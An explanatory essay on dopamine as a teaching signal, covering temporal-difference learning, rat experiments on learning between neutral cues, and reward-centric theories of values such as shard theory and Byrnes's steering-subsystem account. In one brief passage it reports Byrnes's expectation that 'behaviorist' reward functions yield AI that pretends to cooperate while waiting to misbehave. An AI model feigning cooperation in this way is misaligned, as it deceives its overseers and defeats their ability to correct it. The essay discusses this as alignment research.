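# Value-free dopamine teaching signals and reward-centric theories of how agents form values

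## Reward, learned value and prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to change how other nerve cells fire and, over time, how strongly those cells connect. The dopamine neurons that matter most for research on learning lie in two neighbouring midbrain regions, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. In *Diversity matters*, Vogt Weisenhorn, Giesert and Wurst (2016) give counts of 20,000 to 30,000 in rodents and 400,000 to 600,000 in humans. Although these neurons are few, their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps select actions, so a brief change in their firing can affect learning in many places at once.

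Since the 1990s, the standard account has been that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error (RPE), the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before. This account has been influential well beyond neuroscience, and some theories hold that what people care about is largely a product of the rewards that trained them. Experiments since 2017 indicate that dopamine may also drive learning of associations between events that involve no reward. Whether this is a problem for theories of human values depends partly on the meanings of a few easily confused terms, especially "value".

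### What the neurons do

The classic evidence comes from recordings of single neurons in awake monkeys, which *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined with a theory of learning. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired after the light instead of after the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and received no juice, firing fell below its usual rate when the juice would have arrived. This drop came more than a second after the light, and no other event marked the time, so the neurons' activity must have depended on an expectation that included when the juice was due.

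Researchers call such a burst, lasting about a second or less, a dopamine transient. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons responded this way, and their bursts for a morsel of apple looked like those for juice. The signal seemed to reflect how good an event was compared with expectation, not which event it was.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count this pattern among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, although it is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the lower part of the striatum. In mice, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, saw the response to a predicted reward shrink within one session, while the response to the predictive odour took weeks of training to grow. This doesn't quite fit the textbook picture of a single burst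 moving from juice to the light that predicts it, or simple models in which the two responses change together.

### The temporal-difference error

The theory that Schultz and colleagues applied to the recordings was temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. It divides experience into states, such as "light on". For each state s it stores a number V(s), an estimate of all the reward still to come from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. V(s) is the learned value of the state. Each time one state gives way to another, the algorithm computes an error:

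δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state just left, s′ is the state that follows it, and r is the reward that arrives in between. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a delay reduces the worth of a reward; with γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. V(s) is the old prediction. The sum r + γV(s′) is a slightly better-informed prediction, made one step later, and δ (delta) is the gap between them. The algorithm then corrects the old estimate:

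V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error used to correct the estimate. Because V(s′) estimates all the reward still to come, the learner can improve its estimates at every step without waiting for the final outcome.

The first equation reproduces the pattern in the monkey recordings. Suppose the juice counts as 1 and, for simplicity, γ is also 1. In an untrained monkey nothing predicts the juice, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire a burst. After training, the light has a learned value of 1, so the juice produces δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and no burst. The burst occurs instead when the light comes on, because nothing predicts the light and δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice doesn't come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the dip.

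*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) presents these three signs as still the core evidence for the account. It also estimates γ at 0.53 per second from the firing of dopamine neurons in mice, which would mean that a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier estimate was almost the same (0.56) and another was much higher (about 0.9), so the value of γ is still far from certain.

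On this account, dopamine is a teaching signal that controls when connections in other parts of the brain change, and in which direction. Because the signal is a single number, it cannot specify what was better than expected. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an agent learning only from this signal might approach food when it was thirsty.

### Reward, its signal, and what an agent cares about

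Reward is the r in the equation, an event or signal that a learning system treats as good in itself. On the standard account, the dopamine transient is the prediction error, δ. Reward and δ no longer match once an animal has learned its task. A monkey still works for juice that it fully predicts, and the juice is still a reward, but δ is zero when it arrives and the neurons do not respond to it.

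Learned value also differs from an agent's values, meaning what it cares about and pursues for its own sake. The light in the monkey's task acquires a high learned value because juice follows it, but this does not show that the monkey cares about lights. Conversely, a person may care a great deal about how her children fare after her death, even though that outcome can never bring her any reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, a philosophical account, ties desire closely to the brain's reward system, but even it treats a predictive cue as an indicator of a desire and not as a desire in its own right. Values may still derive from reward indirectly, but showing this requires a further argument, because the equations do not explain how it would happen.

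### Blocking and optogenetics

If prediction errors drive learning, an animal should learn nothing about a cue that adds no new information, however often food follows it. Leon Kamin demonstrated this in rats in the late 1960s. Suppose a rat has learned that a light means food. The experimenter then plays a sound with the light, and food follows as before. When later tested with the sound alone, the rat behaves as though the sound predicts nothing. Psychologists call this blocking. In the equation, the light's learned value of 1 already accounts for the food, so δ = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 and the sound gains no value. Changing the amount of food restores learning about the sound. Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing the food's sensory properties does too, which is harder to explain if animals predict only how much reward they will get.

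Blocking creates a situation with no natural prediction error, so experimenters can add an artificial one. They do this with optogenetics, in which a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, and light from an implanted optic fibre then switches those neurons on or off. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) used a typical set-up, in which rats received one second of blue light, flickering 20 times a second, in the ventral tegmental area. Control rats had the same surgery and light but lacked the light-sensitive protein. Steinberg and colleagues had earlier used such stimulation to restore learning about a blocked cue, providing the first strong evidence that dopamine transients cause learning rather than merely accompany it.

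But learning of what? A rat that visits the food port when it hears the sound might have attached a learned value to the sound, or it might have learned that this sound means this food. Sharpe and colleagues observe that almost none of the stimulation experiments checked which. (The same rats would also press a lever just to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, so the teaching signal, once an experimenter produces it artificially, can itself work as a reward.)

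### A tone, a light and food

Sensory preconditioning, which the psychologist W. J. Brogden described in 1939, separates the two kinds of learning in three stages. In the first, an animal hears a tone and then sees a light, without any reward. In the second, the light comes on without the tone, and food follows. In the third, the tone plays alone.

The first learner stores only cached values. A cached value is a learned value stored as a single number, with no record of which outcome it stands for. In this example, food counts as 1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and every estimate starts at zero.

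| Stage | Events | δ | V(tone) afterwards | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, every trial | tone, then light | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, first trial | light, then food | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, second trial | light, then food | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2, many trials | light, then food | close to 0 | 0 | close to 1 |
| 3 | tone alone | 0 | 0 | close to 1 |

During the first stage the light has no value, so there is no prediction error to change the tone's value, V(tone). During the second stage the tone is absent, so V(tone) stays the same. At the test V(tone) is still zero, so the learner predicts no food.

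A learner with a world model knows which events follow which. In the first stage it learns that the tone leads to light, and in the second that light leads to food. When the tone plays, it can combine the two and calculate a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It therefore expects food after the tone, even though food has never followed the tone.

The result depends on the order of training, even though the pairings are identical. In second-order conditioning, the light is paired with food first and the tone with the light afterwards. The first tone–light trial then gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the tone's cached value rises to 0.45, because the light already has learned value.

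Rats go to the food port when they hear a preconditioned tone. They may be inferring food from a world model, or the tone may have a cached value of its own. The tone could gain that value during the second stage if the light reminds the rat of the tone, so that the food's value attaches directly to the remembered tone.

In a devaluation test, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then presents the cue again. An animal that expects that particular food should lose interest in the cue, whereas a cached value would stay the same until the animal had fresh experience of the cue and its consequences. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, found that rats' responses to a preconditioned cue depend on the food's current appeal. This shows that the rats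 expect the food, but the cue may also have a cached value.

Conditioned reinforcement, the other test, measures whether an animal will press a lever that produces only the cue, such as a sound or a light. Rats will press for a food-paired cue even after the food has been devalued, so researchers use the test to measure the cue's own learned value. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, gave rats 12 pairings of two neutral sounds, then paired the second sound with sugar pellets. The rats pressed a lever for the second sound. They pressed no more for the first sound than for a control sound, although they spent more time at the food port when they heard the first sound. Other rats, which had the sugar pairings before the sound pairings, pressed for the first sound too.

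This is strong evidence against the rival explanation, at least for this procedure, and it matches the zero in the table. But it does not quite match the world-model learner, which computes 0.9 for the tone and so should be willing to work for it. These rats were not, so an animal can expect food from a cue without treating the cue as worth having. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum speculate that a preconditioned cue does not automatically give access to the food's value, perhaps because the rat never experienced the cue alongside anything it liked.

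### Three meanings of "value-free"

The "value" in "value-free" means reward or learned value, never what an agent cares about. "Value-free" is still used for three different claims.

"Value-free" can mean that no reward is present while the animal learns, as in the tone–light stage of sensory preconditioning. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release during this stage tracked errors in predicting neutral cues.

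It can also mean that the signal does not vary with reward, which is a stronger claim, as second-order conditioning shows. The tone–light trials contain no food, yet δ is 0.9, only because of food in the past. A signal that measured only how surprising a sound or a movement was would be free of reward in this stronger sense, even while the animal was eating.

"Value-free" can also mean that the learning leaves the cue with no learned value of its own, whatever produced the learning. The usual test is conditioned reinforcement. Sharpe and colleagues made the claim about dopamine-driven learning in 2020. After dopamine neurons were stimulated during the pairing of neutral cues, rats went to the food port when they heard the earlier cue, but would not press a lever to hear it.

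## Theories that trace an agent's values to reward

A reward-centric theory holds that an agent's values come chiefly from the rewards that trained it. Under such a theory, two infants with the same learning machinery and surroundings but different reward functions (the rules that turn events into reward) should grow up caring about different things. If sugar is rewarding for one and company for the other, their values should differ in roughly the way one would guess. An infant for whom nothing was ever rewarding should end up caring about nothing. Genes and culture can still matter a great deal, but mostly through reward. Genes help determine the reward function, and culture affects which rewards a child encounters.

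### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the theory is that reward alone is enough to produce knowledge, abilities and values. An animal learns how the world works because this knowledge brings it more reward. In the weak form, the brain builds its world model by learning to predict what will happen next, whether or not any reward is at stake. Reward then determines only which of the things in that model the animal pursues.

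The difference shows up in the rat that hears a tone and then sees a light, with no food in sight. The weak form expects the rat to learn the pairing, because predicting events is something its brain does anyway. The strong form can accommodate the learning too, but only by adding that noticing such pairings tends to pay off sooner or later. (Whether dopamine's part in this learning refutes either form is a separate question.)

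### Reward as the purpose of all learning

The best-known defence of the strong form is an AI paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Richard Sutton, who helped to invent temporal-difference learning, is one of its four authors.

"Reward is enough" defines reward as a single number that the agent receives from its environment at every step and that measures progress towards a goal. The paper counts only the decision-making part of an animal as the agent, so the animal's body is part of the environment. A squirrel's hunger is therefore a signal from outside the agent.

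A squirrel whose reward is satiation has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff about them when other squirrels are watching. Perception, memory and social cunning need no separate training, because each helps the squirrel get food. Silver and colleagues think that in a rich enough environment, almost any reward would be enough to produce such abilities. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, invent tools, and eventually found a corporation to collect pebbles.

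The hypothesis is a very ambitious account of abilities, but it comes closer to stipulating an agent's values than to explaining them. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may become brilliant, but its goal is still pebble reward, and it wants everything else only as a means to that reward. The hypothesis doesn't explain how a squirrel could come to care about nuts themselves, or about another squirrel. For humans, it suggests that evolution, by selecting for reproductive success, explains the newborn's brain, and that trial-and-error learning from some internal reward explains the adult's.

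The argument does not involve dopamine, and it neither requires nor rules out a separate learner for the world model. The paper allows that an agent may learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to plan, and offers this as one answer to the worry that reward, a single number, is too little to learn from. It rejects the idea that prediction could be enough without reward, since a perfect forecaster would still have no basis for choosing an action. The hypothesis is therefore about the purpose of all the agent's learning. It is easily confused with the claim that reward is the only teaching signal inside the agent, which a single reward-free teaching signal would refute.

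Critics usually complain that the hypothesis explains too much, because for any behaviour, one can invent a reward that it maximises. Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that Silver and his co-authors collect facts that fit their idea without considering other explanations, and overlook the assumptions built into their models. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) likens the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment.

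The 2021 paper anticipates both points. It grants that a reward designed to produce a behaviour can produce it, but makes the stronger claim that abilities also arise from simple rewards that nobody chose with those abilities in mind. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, yet it came up with new opening sequences in Go. As for behaviourism, a reinforcement learner can build and use internal states, so it can remember, predict and plan. The stronger claim keeps the hypothesis from being trivial, though a board game with fixed rules is very different from a human life, and the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

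Another dispute is over whether one number can capture everything an agent cares about. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that it cannot and that an agent may need several separate rewards. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, which is true of many goals but not all. Bowling and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the conditions under which a sum of rewards can represent an agent's goals. Suppose a mother puts her child's safety ahead of any amount of money, and lets money decide only between equally safe options. Her preferences violate one of these conditions, because no finite weight on safety relative to money would be high enough. People at least talk as if some of their values were like this.

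In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) revise their earlier account. They concede that pursuing one fixed reward does not seem to give people an AI they can steer, and they propose a reward function that learns from user feedback. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward, and the user's later satisfaction or annoyance adjusts how the network combines them. They also give an explicit role to a world model, which might predict how the user's sleep would change after a recommendation to join a gym.

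The old hypothesis still holds formally, since, as Silver and Sutton note, one can treat the human feedback as the single overall reward. But the agent's goal at any given time now depends on people's reactions to its earlier actions, and they admit there is no guarantee that it will match what people want. Slides for *Reward is Enough*, a McGill University lecture based on the 2021 paper, suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better slogan. Silver has founded a company to pursue the strong form of the hypothesis in practice. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, the company uses reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data.

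### Shard theory

The shard theory of human values, which AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a clear case of the weak form. Pope and Turner assume that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random and that two objectives then train the brain. Reducing predictive loss, the gap between what the brain predicted and what happened, builds the world model, while reward builds values. The reward comes from fairly crude circuits in the brainstem and midbrain that the genes specify directly.

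Their main example is a baby and a pouch of apple juice. Suppose that one innate circuit produces reward when the baby tastes sugar while hungry. The story then runs as follows:

1. The baby happens to grab a pouch and sip. Reward strengthens whatever brain activity led up to the sip, and she acquires a reflex: if there is juice in front of her, reach for it.
2. Predictive learning gives her a rough model of the room, including objects she can't see. One day she turns round, sees the juice and drinks it. Reward now strengthens turning round when the model places juice behind her.
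3. She learns to plan. The various juice-related habits begin to favour plans that the world model predicts will end in juice.

Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of habits a shard. A person has many shards, which compete to influence decisions, each making some plans more likely to be chosen and others less likely. A shard is most active in situations like those in which reward formed it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. In their account, most of the rewards that taught these people to care about children came when they were face to face with a child.

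The juice shard pushes for juice and not for reward. When the reward arrived, the active parts of the baby's brain represented a juice pouch. They did not represent a sugar circuit, of which she knew nothing, so reward strengthened the pursuit of juice. Offered a wire that would stimulate the sugar circuit directly, an adult with this shard would foresee drinking less juice and the shard would push against the offer. On this view, reward forms people's values without becoming the thing they value. (Turner argues something similar about trained AI systems, which needs evidence of its own.)

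Most of the theory depends on this step, which in turn depends on what gets credit for a reward. If the baby's brain had already represented "a nice taste is coming", reward might have strengthened the pursuit of nice tastes instead. Pope and Turner accept that some hedonistic shards do form, but they think most shards are not hedonistic because of the order in which a child learns concepts. They offer the juice story as speculation and have no measurements of what gets credit.

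Shard theory also uses "value" loosely, for any context-dependent influence on decisions. A craving for doughnuts counts as a value, even if the person would rather not have it. To explain what someone cares about on reflection in terms of shards, one has to add that some shards favour keeping or removing others.

Dopamine has no special role in the theory. The brain must strengthen the thoughts and routines that led to reward, but Pope and Turner deliberately leave open how it does so.

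The most serious objection to these theories comes from behaviour genetics. In twin studies, genetic differences account for about half of the differences between people's personalities, and political attitudes are heritable too. This seems hard to explain if values grow out of each person's history of reward. Defenders reply that a trait can be heritable without being hard-coded. Mathematical ability is heritable, for example, but evolution is very unlikely to have hard-coded algebra. Genes might make some brain regions learn faster in one child than in another, or make smiles more rewarding, so that the children develop different values from similar experiences.

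I find nothing wrong with this reply as far as it goes, but it makes the theory harder to test because almost any pattern of heritability would fit it.

Pope and Turner point out a bigger gap themselves. Someone who regrets a drunken text message the next morning seems to receive a penalty, but no innate circuit can recognise a text message. Pope and Turner do not know how the brain works out that a penalty is due in such a case.

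### Innate drives and a brain that learns from scratch

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has concentrated on that gap. His account, as summarised in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts out like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

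Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures beneath the cortex. Its rules include "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good", but nobody has yet written out the full list. He traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to this function. He thinks that without it, the cortex could do nothing but build a world model by predicting its sensory input. This is again the weak form, applied to all human values.

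*Big picture of phasic dopamine* (Byrnes, 2021) gives an example in which you are walking past an alley and it occurs to you that a new ice-cream shop is at the far end. The thought is better than whatever you were expecting to think, so a burst of dopamine follows. Next time you pass the alley, the shop comes to mind more readily and is more likely to win out over other thoughts. Reward here acts on a thought, well before you get any ice cream, although the thought is promising only because you innately like sweet food.

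The same post gives dopamine three jobs, which Byrnes compares to three ways of marking a school test. The first, like writing one grade at the top, is to signal a reward prediction error for how well life is going overall. The second, like grading each page separately, is to signal errors for a particular activity. In songbirds, for example, fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area project to the vocal motor system, and these carry errors about the song. The third, like writing in the correct answers, is to train a circuit on what it should have done, as when a blow to the head trains a circuit that should have produced a flinch a moment earlier. Byrnes treats predictive learning in the cortex as a further process, separate from dopamine.

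In January 2023 Byrnes added a note that the post contains important errors. He has since rejected its model of the brain's circuits, which the ice-cream example was meant to illustrate, and its explanation of where the "prediction" in reward prediction error comes from. He has also said that almost all of its neuroanatomy is at least partly wrong. He still defends the general reasons why a brain might use more than one training signal. His claim that innate drives are the source of all desires does not depend on the rejected circuit model.

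Byrnes supports that claim with the example of MuZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing programs. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would not start fighting for justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression. He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no set of facts about how things are implies anything about how they ought to be, because a world model contains only facts about how things are.

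The MuZero argument is weaker than it looks because it shows only that an algorithm which acts solely to gain reward needs reward, not that the human brain is such an algorithm. Byrnes grants that language models acquire most of their behaviour by imitating text, but he regards this as a peculiar process with no counterpart in biology, and his argument depends heavily on that judgement. The rodent findings are better evidence for parenting and the desire for company, but not for justice.

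Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would reject the earlier premise that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think evolution equipped it with specialised machinery. Byrnes replies that a cortex can learn from scratch and still have innate structure. Genes can fix its layout and make some patterns easier to learn than others, as long as its output is useless until it has learned something. He also argues that the brain can store something like 10,000 times as much information as the genome contains. That makes it plausible that learning fills in most of the detail, but a small amount of innate content in the right place could still matter a great deal. If the objectors are right, human values may depend on the cortex's own inherited tendencies as well as on reward.

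If Byrnes is right, the most important unknown is the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) complains that researchers who connect neuroscience with AI study almost everything else, especially how rewards update the learner. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, distinguishes "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on what an agent outwardly does, from those that also depend on what it is thinking. Byrnes expects the first kind to lead eventually to AI that pretends to cooperate while waiting for a chance to misbehave. He thinks human social drives are of the second kind. This may help explain the text-message puzzle, since a penalty could respond to the sender's thoughts about other people without any circuit for recognising texts. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he still describes the question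 of which reward function would produce kindness as unsolved.

### Desire as a link to the reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder offers an account of what it is to want something for its own sake, whereas the other theories explain where wanting comes from. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argues that to desire something is to constitute it as a reward, and to be averse to it is to constitute it as a punishment. A disposition to act, or a tendency to feel pleasure when the desired thing happens, might seem to define desire, but Schroeder argues that these are only its typical effects.

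The theory defines an event as a reward for someone if representing that event tends to contribute to the signal that drives reward learning in the brain. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be well. When he hears that her fever has broken, his brain represents her as better, and this representation raises the learning signal. The standing link between the representation and the signal constitutes his desire. That desire normally causes his relief and his willingness to drive to a pharmacy at three in the morning.

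Schroeder's theory fits the definition of a reward-centric theory only loosely. It ties the father's desire to his reward system rather than to his past rewards, and the desire could have come from his genes, years of bedtime stories or anything else that set up that link. The theory also doesn't specify what kind of learning taught him to represent his daughter's health, so it allows a separate learner for the world model but doesn't require one.

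Dopamine matters more here than in any of the other theories, because Schroeder identifies the learning signal in humans with dopamine release from the midbrain. This raises two problems. Good news that the father fully expected should produce no dopamine burst, just as predicted juice produces none in a trained monkey, yet he still wants his daughter to be well. The words "tends to" allow for this, since the same news would have produced a burst if he hadn't expected it. Predictive cues are a harder problem because they also produce bursts, so *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* counts them only as indicators.

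A more philosophical objection relies on a thought experiment rather than neuroscience. An imaginary creature hatches with all its skills and preferences in place and never learns anything. It flees from fire, searches for a mate and is delighted to find one. It seems to want things, even though it never learns from reward.

Schroeder answers by treating desire as a natural kind, like water. People could once imagine water without hydrogen, and chemists were right not to worry about that. If reward learning turns out to underlie both action and pleasure in humans, then human desire consists in reward learning, and the hatchling has something that merely resembles desire. This answer is reasonable, but it makes a theory of desire depend on what neuroscientists discover about one signal. If dopamine drives several kinds of learning, Schroeder needs a way to say which kind makes something a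 reward.

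## Dopamine and learning between neutral events

In the first stage of sensory preconditioning, rats learn which neutral event follows which while δ stays at zero, so dopamine has no role in this stage under standard temporal-difference learning. To test whether dopamine contributes anyway, researchers have stimulated or silenced dopamine neurons while rats learned about lights and sounds. More recently, they have also measured rats' natural dopamine release.

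### Blocking without food

The first of these experiments came from Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse in 2017. It needed a form of blocking without food, in which learning would fail unless an artificial dopamine signal restored it. *How common is a common error term?*, a review of associative learning, describes the first stage of sensory preconditioning as ideal for studying prediction errors between neutral events, because its lights and sounds have little or no biological significance.

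Which light or sound played which part varied from rat to rat. In one version, the procedure ran as follows:

1. On the first day, a flashing light came on for 10 seconds and a siren followed it, 16 times.
2. On the second day, the flashing light sometimes came on together with clicks and sometimes together with white noise, and the siren still followed. There were eight trials of each kind. The clicks and the noise were redundant, because the flashing light already predicted the siren. On other trials a steady light and a tone, both new to the rats, came on together before the siren.
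3. Over the next four days, the siren sounded by itself and two sugar pellets followed.
4. At the test, the rats heard the clicks, the noise and the tone separately, without food.

The rats went to the food port more often in response to the tone than to the white noise. The flashing light had blocked learning about the noise, although there was no reward at the time. The researchers knew of no earlier demonstration that prediction errors govern learning between neutral cues.

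In 18 of the rats, the experimenters could stimulate the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area with light. The other 19 were controls. On trials with the clicks, the experimenters delivered two seconds of stimulation, at the usual 20 pulses a second, starting when the siren began. On trials with the white noise, they delivered the same stimulation two to three minutes after the siren had ended. Stimulation restored the blocked learning, since at the test the 18 rats visited the food port more for the clicks than for the noise, while the controls responded to the two sounds alike.

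A single-number error could also produce this result. Stimulation at the start of the siren would raise δ, and the learner would credit the clicks that came just before, giving them a cached value. To test this, the experimenters devalued the pellets for five of ten stimulated rats by injecting a drug that causes nausea straight after a meal of pellets. The other five had the injection about six hours after eating. The rats with the aversion then went to the food port less than the others when they heard the clicks. Devaluing the pellets would not have changed a cached value, so the rats seem to have expected those particular pellets because they associated the clicks with the siren. The stimulation also could not have directly reinforced visits to the port, because the rats hardly went there during the stage when it occurred.

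The stimulated rats were no quicker than the others to learn that the siren meant food, and they learned no more about the white noise, which preceded the same siren on other trials. Rats learn more readily about salient events (those that strongly attract attention), so a lasting increase in the siren's salience should have improved both kinds of learning. The results therefore count against such an increase as the explanation for the effect of stimulation, but not against a boost that ended with the trial.

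### Silencing the neurons between two sounds

Stimulation shows what dopamine can do, which may differ from what it normally does. The light simultaneously activated whichever neurons had taken up the virus and lay close enough to the optic fibre, and it lasted two seconds, several times longer than a natural burst. The researchers acknowledged that the stimulation was not strictly physiological and ran a second experiment with the opposite manipulation.

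Rats heard a tone followed by a siren, and clicks followed by white noise, 12 times each. In 17 rats, green light silenced dopamine neurons from half a second before the clicks ended until two seconds into the noise. Another 24 rats were controls. Food then followed both the siren and the noise. In the test, the controls spent as much time at the food port during the clicks as during the tone. The rats whose dopamine neurons had been silenced spent less time there during the clicks. They had learned at the normal rate that the noise meant food, so they probably hadn't learned that the clicks led to the noise.

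Dopamine might be necessary for learning without indicating when there is something to learn. On this permissive view, connections can change only if enough dopamine is present, and some other signal supplies the error. Silencing the neurons would impair learning whether dopamine is permissive or supplies the error itself. The stimulation experiment is a little harder to explain on the permissive view, because the controls had their normal supply of dopamine and still learned little about the clicks. But extra dopamine might simply make all learning easier. Costa and colleagues point out that neither silencing nor stimulation can settle which view is right. That requires measuring whether natural dopamine release changes with how predictable an event is.

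### Does the cue become valuable as well?

The devaluation test did not show whether the clicks had also acquired value of their own. Sharpe and colleagues therefore repeated the blocking task with eight stimulated rats and eight controls, shortened the stimulation to one second, and added a test of conditioned reinforcement. The stimulated rats again went to the food port when they heard the clicks. The researchers then replaced the port with two levers, one of which produced the clicks and the other the white noise. The stimulated rats pressed both at the same low rate as the controls. The stimulated rats did press for the siren, so the test could detect learned value.

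This null result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the siren had preceded food 96 times, whereas the clicks had preceded stimulation only eight times. Second-order conditioning is a fairer comparison, and 12 pairings of that kind were enough to make the rats in the study by Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum press for a sound. Eight artificial errors might still not be enough, and eight is too few rats to rule out a small effect.

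Visits to the food port also can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. The rats should make more visits in response to the clicks if stimulation adds learned value to the clicks, but also if it strengthens the association between the clicks and the siren. Sharpe and colleagues designed two further experiments in which the hypotheses make opposite predictions.

One of them relies on an oddity of sensory preconditioning. A few pairings of a tone with a siren make rats respond to the tone later, but many more pairings make them respond less. When the laboratory tested this, rats responded less after 48 pairings than after the usual 12. The usual explanation is that, after long training, the rat treats the siren that follows the tone as a different event from the siren on its own, so when the siren alone later precedes food, the rat does not connect the food with the siren it expects after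 the tone.

In another test, the rats received only 12 pairings, each with stimulation at the start of the siren. If stimulation adds learned value to the tone, the rats should visit the food port more when they hear it. If it instead strengthens the association, it should act like extra training, and the rats should visit less. As usual, the 14 controls responded more to the tone than to a comparison sound that had never led to food, but the 14 stimulated rats showed no such difference. The stimulated rats also would not press a lever for the tone.

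A response that disappears is ambiguous evidence, because it would also disappear if the stimulation had merely disrupted learning. The argument therefore also depends on the blocking experiments, where much the same stimulation helped rats learn, which makes disruption unlikely.

The other experiment used food from the start and gave the rats four kinds of trial, in random order:

| Trial | Food | Stimulation |
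|---|---|---|
| Chime alone | No | None |
| Siren alone | Yes | None |
| Flashing light, then chime | Yes | At the start of the chime |
| Flashing light, then siren | No | At the start of the siren |

The rats had to learn about combinations of cues, because the flashing light reversed what each sound meant and so no separate value for each cue could solve the task. If stimulation adds learned value, the flashing light should become highly valuable, since it came just before every burst. The rats should then expect food whenever the light appears, even on trials without food, and find the task harder. If stimulation instead strengthens associations, they should learn the combinations faster.

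Six stimulated rats learned faster than six controls, both when the combination led to food and when it did not. In a final session, the experimenters left out the stimulation on half the trials, and the rats behaved the same with or without it. The stimulation had therefore changed what the rats knew, not just made them more eager at the time.

By then the flashing light had preceded stimulation 280 times, which answers the objection about the small number of pairings. Yet the stimulated rats pressed no more for the light than the controls did. (Both groups pressed more for the light than for the sounds, possibly because the light was above the levers and drew them there.) With only six rats in each group, a moderate increase could have gone undetected. But if each of the 280 bursts had added to the light's cached value, the increase should have been large enough to see.

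The statistical evidence for the positive results in the 2017 and 2020 experiments is also modest. Most of the decisive comparisons have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. If the manipulation had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur by chance in three to five experiments out of a hundred. The laboratory did not calculate in advance how many rats it needed. Together, the results make a stronger case than any one comparison, because the hypothesis of stronger associations correctly predicted more responding in one task, less in another and better discrimination in a third.

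### When stimulation works as a reward

The rats pressed a lever for stimulation, which showed that it can work as a reward. Under the right conditions, it can also make a cue valuable. Sharpe and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which rats experienced a cue and stimulation together many times, with no other event for the cue to predict. The cue then became reinforcing, so it could get rats to press a lever for it, which the clicks had failed to do.

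Campbell and colleagues found something similar in the dopamine signal itself. They let five mice smell an odour and then, on three quarters of the trials, stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. They adjusted the stimulation to match a drop of water. The stimulation took the place of a reward, in that the odour gradually came to trigger dopamine release, and release dipped when the expected stimulation did not come. Three control mice showed neither change.

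Sharpe and colleagues regard such findings as complementary to their own. In their tasks, the dopamine burst coincided with an external event, such as the siren, and the rats learned to connect the cue with that event. When stimulation comes without such an event, the burst may have a different effect. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments it compares also differ in many other ways, including the number of pairings, the neurons involved and the strength of the stimulation.

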